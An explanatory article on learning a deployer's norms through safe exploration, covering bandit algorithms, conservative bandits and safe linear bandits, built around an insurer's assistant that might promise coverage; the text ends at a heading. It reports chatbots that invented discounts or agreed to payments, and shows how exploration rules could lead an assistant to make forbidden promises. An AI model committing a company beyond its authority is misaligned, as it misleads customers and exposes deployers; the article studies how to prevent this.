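# Learning a deployer's norms from limited feedback without harmful exploration

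## The learning problem and its risks

Learning a deployer's norms means working out which behaviour an organisation will accept from an AI system it is already using. A deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use and answers for its behaviour there. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the EU AI Act's similar definition: any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", outside personal non-professional use. A norm is a rule or expectation, written or not, about which behaviour is acceptable in one deployment. The most direct way for a system to learn whether doubtful behaviour is acceptable is to try it, but a trial on a real customer can do real harm. Two bodies of research are relevant. One is the mathematics of bandit algorithms, which repeatedly make the same kind of choice under uncertainty and often come with proofs about their mistakes. The other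 is a newer set of methods for adapting language models after release.

Many deployers cannot avoid the problem by writing down every norm beforehand. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guardrails that adapt to local norms, points to local privacy rules, users' shifting expectations and a tolerance for risk that depends on the task. In one of its examples, sharing information between colleagues may be fine for routine coordination but wrong when it involves a client's insurance details and nobody has established a need to know. A deployer may notice such a boundary only when a case comes up, and reactions that a system could learn from are rare.

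Suppose an insurer's customer assistant, built on a language model, handles 10,000 conversations a month. The assistant may explain a policy but must not promise coverage (commit the insurer to paying a claim). Quoting the clause on burst pipes is clearly an explanation, and "we will pay for your new kitchen" is clearly a promise. A reply such as "claims like yours usually go through" falls in between. The insurer's compliance staff have never ruled on that sentence, and they might rule differently for a lost phone and a burnt-down house.

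Chatbots that crossed lines of this sort have already drawn companies into disputes with customers. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* dates companies' legal exposure for such answers from that ruling. Moneywise reports that a home-warranty company's chatbot agreed to pay a Utah homeowner $3,000, and that the company then refused to pay because the bot had been "miscommunicating". In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Utah's consumer protection director rejected "the chatbot did it" as an excuse, though her division did not investigate. Insurers run such assistants at scale. Hinton (2026) reports in *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* that the AI agents of one supplier, Liberate, handle more than 3.5 million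 voice transactions a month, and describes the question of who pays for a wrong answer about coverage as unsettled.

### A repeated choice with partial feedback

The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) recounts that Thompson introduced the problem for clinical trials, where some patients receive the worse treatment during the experiment and are harmed by it. The insurer's problem fits a version called the contextual bandit, in which the learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks one action and learns the result of only that action.

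Each conversation is one round. The learner first sees a context, such as the customer's question and the policy the customer holds. It then picks an action, simplified here to either explaining or promising. It receives a reward, say 1 if the customer rates the answer helpful and 0 if not. In the version relevant here, it also receives a separate harm signal, which is 1 if the reply committed the insurer to paying and 0 if not. The learner doesn't see the reward or harm signal that the other reply would have produced. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this restriction bandit feedback.

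The harm signal has to stay separate from the reward signal because harmful actions can be popular. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, give the example of parents who do not want a film recommender to offer their children certain films, however highly the children would rate them. Customers also like to hear promises of coverage. If the insurer merged harm and reward into one score, approval from enough customers could outweigh the harm of a forbidden promise.

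A policy, in this literature, is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in each context. (The insurer's product has the same name, but the context should keep the two apart.) Regret measures how well the learner does against the best policy π\* allowed in the comparison. If μ(x, a) is the expected reward of action a in context x, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [ μ(xₜ, π\*(xₜ)) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ],

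the total reward lost by choosing aₜ where π\* would have chosen better. The word "allowed" carries a lot of weight. Suppose explanations earn 0.6 on average and promises 0.8. An assistant that explains in all 10,000 conversations has a regret of 2,000 if the comparison includes policies that promise, and a regret of zero if it includes only policies that respect the norm.

The learner can't observe an action's expected reward directly, so it estimates it by averaging noisy results and needs to know how far off that average might be. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit, computed from the data so far, that holds for an unknown quantity with a stated probability. For an action tried n times, Slivkins sets the bounds at the observed average plus or minus a radius of √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds. For a fixed number of trials, the probability that the average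 differs from the expected reward by more than this radius is at most 2/T⁴. The radius shrinks as the action is tried more often.

### How a learner comes to try a harmful action

Suppose the insurer switches on a learner after 1,005 of the month's conversations. The assistant explained in 1,000 of them, and 600 customers found the answer helpful. It promised coverage in the other five, and two customers found that helpful. For now, the learner receives rewards but no harm signal.

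An upper-confidence rule picks the action with the highest upper bound on its average reward. That bound can be high because the action has done well or because the learner knows little about it. With T = 10,000, the radius is about 0.14 for explaining and 1.92 for promising, which gives upper bounds of 0.74 and 2.32. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so after five trials the bound for promising excludes no possible average, but the assistant still promises coverage because that bound is higher. If promises keep averaging a reward of 0.4, the assistant makes about 160 of them in a row before their upper bound drops below 0.74. With no earlier data, the rule would have tried both actions within the first two conversations.

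The proof behind the rule allows far more promises. As Slivkins shows, while the confidence bounds hold, the rule chooses an inferior action only if that action's upper bound reaches the best action's true mean. That upper bound is at most two radii above the inferior action's true mean, so the gap between the two means cannot exceed two radii. Solving for n gives a maximum of roughly 8 ln T / gap² trials, or about 1,840 promises in 10,000 conversations for a gap of 0.2. This is the favourable case, in which customers like promises less. If they like them more, promising scores best on the only measure the learner has, and the rule settles on it.

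Thompson sampling explores by a random draw instead. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate, draws one rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, each distribution is a beta distribution whose two parameters start at 1. Each success adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) includes an example with the same counts as the insurer's, plus a third action that is almost certainly inferior. The action with five trials still has an 18% chance of being chosen, which is also the probability, given the data, that it is the best one. The assistant would promise coverage in nearly one of every five conversations at first, and less often as the evidence against promises built up.

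Both rules are working as intended here. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the best average so far, would keep explaining and never find out whether it was wrong about the alternative. In simulations by Russo and colleagues with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, greedy learners sometimes kept choosing an inferior action after a lucky start. The insurer has a similar problem with doubtful replies. It should remove the outright promise from the list of actions. But if it also removes everything that resembles a promise, the assistant will never learn whether "claims like yours usually go through" was acceptable.

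Adding the harm signal helps, though the learner may still have to cause some harm to learn from it. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, study a learner that keeps an action available as long as the lower confidence bound on its harm stays within the limit. They prove that the expected number of unsafe choices grows only with the logarithm of T. How quickly the insurer's learner drops an unsafe reply depends on how far the reply's harm rate exceeds the limit. With a limit of 1%, their formula implies that if a reply always commits the insurer, the learner drops it after at most four trials, even late in the month. It could use a phrase that misleads 3% of customers about 1,200 times before dropping it, because telling 3% from 1% takes that much data. Both figures assume that the harm signal arrives after every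 reply.

### Four different promises

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, and an algorithm that is safe in one sense may be unsafe in another. The mildest sense is that average performance stays near a baseline. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, imagine a manager who lets a learner handle some of the company's traffic and shuts it down if it loses too much. They require the learner's total expected reward to be, at all times, at least (1 − α) times what the company's existing policy would have earned. If the existing policy is to explain, which earns 0.6 per conversation, and α is 0.05, the learner's expected total after 10,000 conversations must be at least 5,700, against 6,000 for the existing policy. Because the requirement concerns only reward, an assistant that promises coverage to everyone meets it if each promise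 earns 0.8.

A deployer may instead want each action's expected harm to stay under a limit. This requirement is natural in clinical trials, where Chen and colleagues point out that alternating between useless placebos and effective but harmful drugs does no good. Such a limit excludes the outright promise, however popular it is. But it does not cap total harm, which grows with traffic. A reply just under a 1% limit still does harm about 100 times in 10,000 conversations, and twice as often if traffic doubles.

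A budget for total harm has the opposite weakness, which Chen and colleagues demonstrate with two actions. One has an expected reward of 1/2 and no harm, and the other has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1. If these are the values for explaining and for promising coverage, an insurer's assistant with a budget of 100 promises a month gets the most reward by making all 100 and then explaining. Every one of those promises would break a 1% harm limit on each action. Chen and colleagues add that a limit on the policy's average harm has the same weakness, because the learner can stay within it while promising coverage in a random 1% of conversations.

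Some harms are irreversible. A customer who is wrongly told that a policy covers floods might cancel a separate flood policy and then lose the house in a flood. One such case in 10,000 conversations barely changes the average, so a limit on expected harm can permit it. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An expected value combines the two into one number, which can hide severe outcomes, as an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. At each step, a system can either stop or take an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If average damage may not exceed five units, the best policy takes the action with probability 5/6 at each step. Average damage is then five units, but about one run in six ends with ten or more. If damage may not exceed five units in any run, the best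 policy takes the action exactly five times.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this stricter requirement, that total cost stay below a threshold with probability one, as a separate problem. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a limit on expected cost implies a limit on the probability of leaving a set of safe states if the cost function is chosen suitably, but the two limits are not equivalent. When a loss would be irreversible, even a small permitted probability may be too high.

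### Three questions for any method

How much a method can offer the insurer depends on its assumptions about what the learner knows to be safe at the start, who observes violations, and what lets the learner generalise from one case to another.

A cautious learner that may take only actions it has already shown to be harmless cannot begin unless it is given a safe action at the start. The insurer is fairly well placed because it has a baseline policy, meaning one already in use that it accepts and can always fall back on. Its policy is to quote the relevant clause and pass any question about a claim to a member of staff. Even that reply may harm some customers, such as someone with a flooded kitchen who waits two days for a call back.

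Many of the proofs assume that a harm signal arrives. In practice, someone has to notice and report the violation, meaning any action or policy that breaks a safety constraint. Customers are unlikely to report a promise of coverage because they welcome it, and they discover the problem only when the money isn't paid, as the homeowner in Utah did. The reporting rate is the share of violations that someone notices and reports to the system. If the assistant makes 200 prohibited promises in a month and the reporting rate is 5%, the system receives ten reports, and a learner that treats unreported promises as acceptable underestimates the harm by a factor of twenty.

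Generalisation matters because the assistant will almost never see the same conversation twice. A learner choosing between two fixed actions with no context can average the rewards from each, but a learner handling free text needs some assumption that connects one case to the next. Kazerouni and colleagues describe each pair of context and action by a list of numbers, called features, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner can then use each conversation to learn about all the others, but the confidence bounds can be wrong if the assumption is false. For an insurer, the features would have to distinguish "claims like yours usually go through" from "your claim will go through", even though the two sentences share most of their words.

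## Conservative bandits: exploring without falling below the existing policy

An organisation that already has an acceptable way of doing something can hold its experiments to that standard. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose website earns money from clicks. Its manager suspects that a different landing page would earn more. But Zonlex needs cash to operate, so its revenue may never fall more than 10% behind what the current page would have brought in. An ordinary bandit algorithm would probably break that condition early on, because it experiments most before it has much data.

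Let μ₀ be the expected reward of the baseline action and μ(aₛ) the expected reward of the action that the learner takes in round s. Wu and colleagues require that, at every round t,

Σₛ₌₁ᵗ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t.

For Zonlex, α is 0.1. Because the condition applies at every round, only an earlier surplus can offset a loss.

### Saving up for an experiment

The left side minus the right side is the learner's credit, which Wu and colleagues call its budget. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the credit, and each action with an expected reward below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

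Conservative UCB starts each round with the upper-confidence rule from the previous section, which proposes the action with the highest upper bound. It then calculates a pessimistic total for accepting the proposal, counting baseline rounds at their known value and every other action, including the proposed one, at its lower confidence bound. If this total reaches the limit of (1 − α)μ₀t, the algorithm takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which increases its margin above the limit. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the true total can't fall below the limit.

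Suppose the insurer sets α to 0.05 and its baseline reply, quoting the relevant clause, earns 0.6 on average. Each baseline reply adds 0.03 to the credit. An untested reply might earn nothing, which would use up 0.57, so the assistant quotes the clause 19 times before trying something new in the twentieth conversation. If the new reply does earn nothing, the expected total is 11.4, exactly 95% of the 12 that twenty baseline replies would have earned. The number of baseline replies needed per experiment is (1 − α)/α, whatever the baseline earns. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) gives the rate as roughly one exploration in every 1/α steps.

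Each further trial of a good new reply requires fewer baseline conversations as evidence comes in. Suppose the new reply is a reassuring one, "claims like yours usually go through", and customers' ratings of it average 0.8. With the confidence radius from the previous section and T = 10,000, the lower bound on the total rating from n trials is 0.8n − √(18.4n), while the limit requires 0.57n. The shortfall peaks at about 20 after 87 trials and then shrinks. Each baseline conversation contributes 0.03 above the limit, so about 670 of them cover the peak shortfall, and from then on the assistant can use the reassuring reply every time. With α at 0.01, the same calculation gives about 3,700 baseline conversations.

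A simpler method would play the baseline until the credit covered the largest loss that an ordinary algorithm could run up, and then switch to that algorithm. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB mixes saving and exploring, and the price becomes an added term. With K alternatives to the baseline and n rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

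√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. An ordinary upper-confidence algorithm has the first term too, so the second is the cost of caution. That cost is smaller when the baseline is nearly as good as the best action, because playing it then loses little.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some set of expected rewards, any algorithm that meets the limit has expected regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn/51.5), if n is large enough. This holds even if the limit applies only to the final total. Every method therefore has high worst-case regret when α is very small. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the learner can make only a fixed number of bad trials, however long it runs. With α = 0.0001, the insurer's assistant would try its first new reply in conversation 10,000.

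The deployer does not need to know the baseline's reward μ₀ exactly, because Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates it as it goes, with regret of the same order. They design a separate algorithm with a similar check for alternatives whose rewards can change arbitrarily over time, as they might when a storm brings in a different sort of claim. This algorithm also stays within the limit, but the added term in its regret bound grows to the order of 1/(αμ₀)². For stable rewards, the guarantee covers expected reward, so an unlucky month can still end below 95%. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes later work that applies the limit to the rewards actually received.

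### Learning across different conversations

Conservative UCB treats each action as having one fixed average reward, but whether a reply is helpful depends on the customer. CLUCB, the contextual version by Kazerouni and colleagues, generalises using the linear model from the previous section, a weighted sum of d features. It estimates the weights by regularised least squares and keeps a confidence set, an ellipsoid of all the weights that fit the data well enough. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the learner has more data. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true weights at every round.

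The algorithm proposes the reply with the highest reward under any weights in the set. Then it finds the weights in the set that give the proposal and all its earlier experiments the lowest combined reward. If the total would still reach the limit under those weights, the assistant gives the proposed reply. Otherwise, it gives the baseline reply.

The cost of this caution stops growing after a while. After m experiments, the uncertainty about their total reward is of the order of d√m, apart from logarithms. Meanwhile the optimistic rule keeps moving towards the best replies, which are at least as good as the baseline, so its experiments add credit roughly in proportion to m. A quantity proportional to m eventually overtakes one proportional to √m, just as 0.23n overtook √(18.4n) for the reassuring reply, and after that the check never fails again. The number of baseline rounds therefore has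 a ceiling that does not depend on how long the learner runs. Apart from logarithms, it is of the order of

d² / (αr(αr + Δ)),

where r is the lowest expected reward the baseline ever earns and Δ is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best reply. If the baseline is sometimes the best reply, Δ is zero, and halving α makes the ceiling four times as high.

The proof's upper bound on baseline rounds is constant, but it can be enormous. With four features, α = 0.05, r = 0.6, Δ = 0, a failure probability of 0.1%, noise of 0.5 and the other constants set to 1, it is about 760 million rounds. The insurer has 10,000 conversations a month. CLUCB did far better in simulations by Kazerouni and colleagues, which used 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline. It began with a stretch of baseline rounds and came close to the performance of the ordinary linear algorithm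 within 40,000 rounds. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the performance limit, while the ordinary algorithm often did, especially when α was small.

Sometimes the learner doesn't know the context. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts CLUCB to a farm adviser that has only a weather forecast when it recommends a crop. The regret added by caution still doesn't grow with time. An insurer's assistant is in a similar position when a customer's description of the damage fits several kinds of claim.

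CLUCB also plays the baseline more often than it needs to. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) attribute this partly to its loose estimate of past rewards. They call their algorithm CLUCB2, a name Kazerouni and colleagues had already used for a version of CLUCB that estimates the baseline's reward. The new algorithm adds up the rewards the learner actually received and subtracts an allowance for noise that does not grow with the number of features. When the optimistic proposal fails the check, CLUCB goes straight to the baseline, while the new algorithm takes the most promising of the replies that pass. In a test with users' ratings of 40 jokes and α = 0.01, the new algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret, although the theoretical bound is of the same order for both.

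The linear assumption is a bigger problem for text, where replies with similar features can have very different consequences. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with any model that can learn to predict losses as data arrives, including a neural network. Losses range from 0 to 1, and the learner's total loss must stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's.

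Their algorithm C-SquareCB predicts the cost ŷ of each of K actions and gives each action a, other than the one that looks best, the probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ(ŷ(a) − ŷ(best))).

The action that looks best gets the remaining probability. With two actions, γ = 100 and a predicted gap of 0.2, the worse-looking action has a 4.5% chance of being drawn. After drawing an action, the learner checks whether the predicted total cost, plus an allowance for prediction error, stays within the limit. The allowance replaces the confidence set, which is hard to construct for a neural network. The size of the allowance depends on how much less accurate the model is than the best model in its class. The proof assumes that some model in that class gives the true expected costs.

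For neural networks, Deb and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(KT log T) plus K log T/(αy(Δ + αy)), where y is the baseline's lowest loss. The second term is the extra regret from caution, which now grows with the logarithm of time instead of staying constant. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces T in the main term with the best policy's total loss and adds a logarithmic factor, which helps if the best policy rarely goes wrong.

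The allowance is large at the insurer's scale. After 100 experiments, with δ = 0.05 and the smallest prediction error that the proof permits, it is about 371, even though the total loss from 100 replies cannot exceed 100. If the baseline reply has an average loss of 0.4 and α is 0.05, each baseline conversation adds 0.02 of credit, so it takes about 18,550 baseline conversations to cover the allowance.

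Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets over 5,000 rounds, with a loss of 0.01 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Both had lower regret than the linear method and stayed within the limit. Without the safety check, the same algorithms sometimes violated it. But the baseline always chose the same label, a much weaker standard than a company's working system. They also tuned the exploration parameter by hand and left out a random perturbation of the network that their proof uses, so the results are better evidence of how well the approach works than of the theorem.

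Even the neural version chooses from a list of K actions. It could pick among approved replies, or among several models with the current one as the fallback, but its guarantee does not cover a language model that generates free-form text.

### Checking less often and starting from logs

Because managers seldom check performance after every conversation, Garcelon and colleagues consider a limit that applies only at checkpoints, say once a month. An action is allowed if playing the baseline for the rest of the month would still bring the total up to the limit, so the learner can perform badly early and make up for it later. With α = 0.05, the insurer's assistant could give 500 replies worth nothing in its first 500 conversations, quote the clause in the other 9,500 and finish the month exactly at 95%. When the checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra regret from caution disappears from the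 regret bound. If checkpoints can fall at any time, the learner has to be careful at every step. Managers who check monthly may not mind when the bad replies come, but 500 in a row could do a lot of damage before anyone looks.

A learner can also begin with records of what the existing policy did. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents SEA, an algorithm that trains a new policy on these records while the old one keeps serving users. SEA estimates how the new policy would have performed by reweighting the logged rewards. An action's rewards count double if the new policy would choose it twice as often as the old one did. SEA switches policies only when the lower confidence bound on the new policy's reward is at least as high as the upper bound on the current one's. The new policy then produces more data, and the process repeats.

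This works only if the old policy sometimes varied what it did. An assistant that always quotes the clause provides no evidence about any other reply. Suppose it gave the reassuring reply at random in 1% of conversations. Under Jagerman and colleagues' formula, with δ = 0.05 and average ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, SEA would need a little over 30,000 conversations before it switched to the reassuring reply. By then, more than 300 customers would have received that reply, so the "safe" policy would already have done some of the exploration and any harm that came with it.

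Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any given time, SEA avoids switching to a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% in their experiments. Since SEA compares the policies at every round, the chance of at least one bad switch over a month could be higher than 10%. They saw no bad switches in their tests on text classification and document ranking. With nearly random clicks on one of the ranking datasets, an ordinary online method fell below the baseline, but SEA kept the old policy. On the two other ranking datasets, SEA never switched under such noise and missed improvements that the online method found. A version of SEA without confidence bounds often improved sooner and stayed safe in every test, but it has no guarantee.

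### Nineteen good answers and one breach

All these methods protect total or average reward, but a deployer's norms often concern single actions. If the insurer's assistant tells a customer in the twentieth conversation "we will pay for your new kitchen", the reward from the 19 good answers before it can offset the breach, but those answers don't help the customer who relied on the promise. The breach may not even lower the total, since a promise that customers like adds to it.

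Katariya and colleagues similarly objected that, in film recommendation, a limit on the total lets the learner occasionally show someone a list of only terrible films. They propose keeping most of the existing list and replacing one film at a time. In tests on real film data, their algorithm learned good lists without breaking this stricter limit. The remedy suits recommendations because one bad film in a list of ten does little harm. It suits the insurer less well because a single sentence promising coverage is enough to cause a dispute, whatever the rest of the reply contains.

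The saving mechanism works only when the limit applies to a total. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that it fails when the limit applies to each episode separately, because credit from one episode can't offset a shortfall in another. Limits on every action, the subject of the next section, need a different approach.

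Counting harm in the reward, as defenders of conservative bandits might propose, does not change how many baseline replies make up for a breach. Suppose the insurer subtracts 100 points for each unauthorised promise, so that one breach outweighs many helpful answers. Wu and colleagues assume expected rewards between 0 and 1, so the insurer has to rescale. A harmless, helpful reply now scores 1, a breach that the customer also finds unhelpful scores 0, and the baseline earns 0.996. With α still at 0.05, 19 baseline replies make up for one such breach, as before. A penalty of 1,000 or a million would give the same ratio, because the ratio depends only on α.

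For the penalty to have an effect, the insurer must also lower α. Keeping the original allowance of 0.03 points per conversation requires an α of about 0.0003. The learner then needs about 3,350 baseline conversations to offset each breach, which still allows roughly three breaches a month. It needs the same number before it first tries any new reply, even a harmless one, because it has to assume the worst until it has evidence.

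The same problem arises in the formulation that Deb and colleagues use if only breaches count as losses. The better the existing policy is at avoiding harm, the longer the learner has to wait before it can experiment. If the baseline commits a breach in one conversation in 1,000 and α is 0.05, it takes about 20,000 baseline conversations before the constraint allows one certain breach. If the baseline never did any harm, the learner could never try anything that might. The analysis rules out this case by assuming that the baseline always has some loss.

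Putting harm into the reward also requires someone to notice it. If only 5% of harms are reported, a penalty of 100 points has the same average effect as a penalty of 5 applied every time. Compliance staff would also have to set the penalty before they knew which replies were breaches. They might manage this for a disputed phone claim, but it is much harder to set a penalty for advice that leads a customer to cancel flood cover before losing the house.

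Developers commonly fine-tune language models on comparisons between replies, which make it even harder to track a learner's reward against the baseline. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two options and sees only which one the user prefers. Comparisons reveal differences in quality but not the overall level, so a learner that uses CLUCB's check unchanged may keep losing reward at a constant rate. The proposed learner scores each option by its probability of beating the best one available, and counts only the better of the two options shown. When credit runs out, it shows the baseline next to an option it can learn from, which meets the limit whatever that option is. For the insurer, the pair could be the clause on burst pipes and a promise to pay for the kitchen, and the customer would read both.

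## Safe linear bandits: a limit on every action

A limit on every action removes the credit that conservative bandits save up. If the insurer's assistant may cause an expected harm of at most τ in any conversation, 19 harmless replies earn it nothing for the twentieth. With h(aₜ) as the expected harm of the action in round t, the requirement is

h(aₜ) ≤ τ for every round t = 1, …, T.

The strictest algorithms ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no round violates this limit. This includes the first conversation, when the learner has no data.

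### Why the learner needs a safe starting point

Suppose the assistant can give reply A or reply B, exactly one of which is a breach, and it has no data on which. Its probability p of picking A is therefore the same in either case. It commits a breach with probability p if A is the breach and 1 − p if B is, and one of these is at least 50%. With ten replies of which only one is acceptable, the worst-case probability of a breach is at least 90%. These bounds hold for any algorithm that has no data.

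Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for a limit that applies from the first round. They also show that knowing one is not enough. If the actions are unrelated, quoting the clause a thousand times gives the learner no information about the reassuring reply, and it can find out whether that reply is safe only by risking it. The learner also needs an assumption that lets it use evidence about safe actions to judge untried ones.

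### Widening the safe region

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) assumes that loss and harm are both linear in the action. An action is a list of numbers x, its expected loss is a weighted sum μ·x with unknown weights μ, and its harm μ·Bx must not exceed a limit c. The learner knows the matrix B and the limit c. It sees a noisy loss after each action but never sees μ·Bx, so it learns about harm only by learning μ from the losses. An insurer using this version would have to know exactly how customers' ratings translate into harm.

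Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with a known upper bound S on the length of μ. Any action for which Bx has length at most c/S is safe whatever μ is, and the learner picks randomly from these actions for a fixed number of rounds. It then builds a confidence set for μ and keeps only the actions that would be safe under every μ in the set. Of these, it takes the action with the lowest loss, evaluating each action under the μ in the set that makes its loss smallest.

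A one-dimensional example shows how the safe region grows, this time with harm observed directly. Suppose the insurer can choose how reassuring a reply is by setting x between 0 (quoting the clause) and 1 (promising payment). Compliance staff score the harm of each reply, and the scores have mean θx and standard deviation 0.1. The limit on the mean is 0.3 and the true θ is 0.5, so the highest safe setting is 0.60. The insurer knows only that θ is at most 1.5, so it can be sure only that settings up to 0.2 are safe.

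After n trials at 0.2, the standard error of the estimated θ is 0.1/(0.2√n), or 0.05 after 100 trials. If the estimate equals the true θ and the learner adds two standard errors, it must allow for a θ of 0.60, so it permits settings up to 0.3/0.60 = 0.50. After 400 trials, the standard error is 0.025 and the permitted setting is about 0.55. Trials at higher settings reduce the standard error faster, because the harm is larger relative to the noise. A learner that follows its first 100 trials with 100 more at 0.50 can go up to 0.56.

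A margin of two standard errors is rough and will sometimes fail, and the learner relies on it thousands of times. Amani and colleagues use a wider margin that holds in all rounds at once. With δ = 0.05 and a regularisation constant of 0.01, it permits only 0.40 after 100 trials and 0.48 after 400.

How much regret this caution adds depends on the slack of the best safe action, which is the distance between its harm and the limit. If the slack is positive and the learner knows its size, a random phase whose length grows only logarithmically with T is enough for the permitted region to include the best action. From then on the learner does as well as an ordinary linear bandit, with regret of order √T log T.

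If the slack is zero, the permitted region may never quite include the best action. After T′ random rounds, the boundary is still uncertain by about 1/√T′, so the remaining rounds lose about T/√T′ in total. The random rounds themselves lose about T′. These two losses balance when T′ is about T^(2/3), so the regret is also about T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. The same bound applies if the slack is positive but unknown. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million conversations is 1,000 if the slack is positive and known, and 10,000 otherwise.

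The bad case, in which the best safe action has no slack, is the usual one whenever the limit matters. Amani and colleagues assume a convex set of actions. In such a set, a best safe action with slack is also the best action overall, so the limit doesn't exclude anything better. If the insurer's customers prefer more reassurance, the best safe setting on the dial is exactly 0.60, which leaves no slack.

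Later work suggests that the slower rate came from the method, not the problem. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified algorithm with regret of order √T log T in the same setting. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) prove regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a version of Thompson sampling with a linear limit in every round. They found that its random draws also help expand the set of permitted actions. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) combine known safe actions with exploratory ones and obtain regret of order √T log T when the limit is a floor on each round's expected reward.

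### The price of a barely safe baseline

In Pacchiano and colleagues' setting, the learner observes a reward and a noisy cost in every round. It starts from a safe action with reward r₀ and cost c₀, which is below the limit τ. Their algorithm permits an action only if its highest plausible cost is within the limit, then picks the permitted action with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

The best action may at first be outside the permitted region. The proof therefore assumes that the learner can take a partial step: for any available action, every point on the straight line between it and the safe action is available too. Part of the way along the line to the best action is always permitted. The algorithm inflates its optimism about reward enough to make up for the part of the line it can't yet use. Apart from logarithms, its regret is of the order of

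(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T,

where d is the number of features. If quoting the clause earns 0.6 and has a harm of 0.1 against a limit of 0.3, the factor in front is 3. If it has a harm of 0.29, the factor is 41. A baseline close to the limit leaves little room to experiment, however acceptable it is.

Some of this regret is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, every algorithm has regret of at least order (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² on some problem. Halving the slack, τ − c₀, quadruples this lower bound. With several limits, their upper bound on regret depends on the smallest slack, so an insurer that adds a privacy norm to its norm on promises may slow learning about both. The deployer does not have to know r₀ and c₀ exactly, because the learner can estimate them by repeating the safe action at the start.

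They also study a weaker limit that applies only to the average harm of the learner's random choice in each round. This version works even for unrelated actions, because the learner can give an untested reply in a small random share of conversations. Because the limit is on the average, the few customers who get that reply may receive an outright promise.

### Smooth harm instead of linear harm

Harm may rise slowly along one part of the dial and quickly along another. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) replaces the straight line with a smooth curve. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a seed set of safe actions and models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It also assumes a known constant L that limits how fast the function can change with distance.

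SafeOpt keeps rewards above a floor, but the same rule works for a ceiling on harm. If u(x) is the upper confidence bound on the harm of a tested action x, the learner can certify another action x′ as safe when

u(x) + L · distance(x, x′) ≤ τ.

The algorithm uses newly certified actions to certify others. It tests the action it is least certain about among the safe actions that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

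Suppose tests at 0.2 on the insurer's dial have brought the upper bound on harm down to 0.12. With L = 0.5, the true slope, the learner can certify settings up to 0.56 in one step. With L = 2, a more cautious choice, it can certify settings only up to 0.29 and has to run new tests there before going further. If L is too small, the learner could certify harmful settings.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests only safe actions and comes close to the best action it can reach from the seed set by steps of this kind. That action may not be the best overall, because if harmful actions separate two groups of acceptable ones, the learner stays in the group where it started.

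SafeOpt was tested on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the floor. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the floor, while an ordinary algorithm's fourth recommendation fell below it. A second test used recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, for whom a bad electrode setting can be painful. In both tests, the ordinary algorithm soon broke the limit, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set with very few violations. Films and electrode settings suit the method because similar choices tend to have similar results.

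### Accepting violations that shrink

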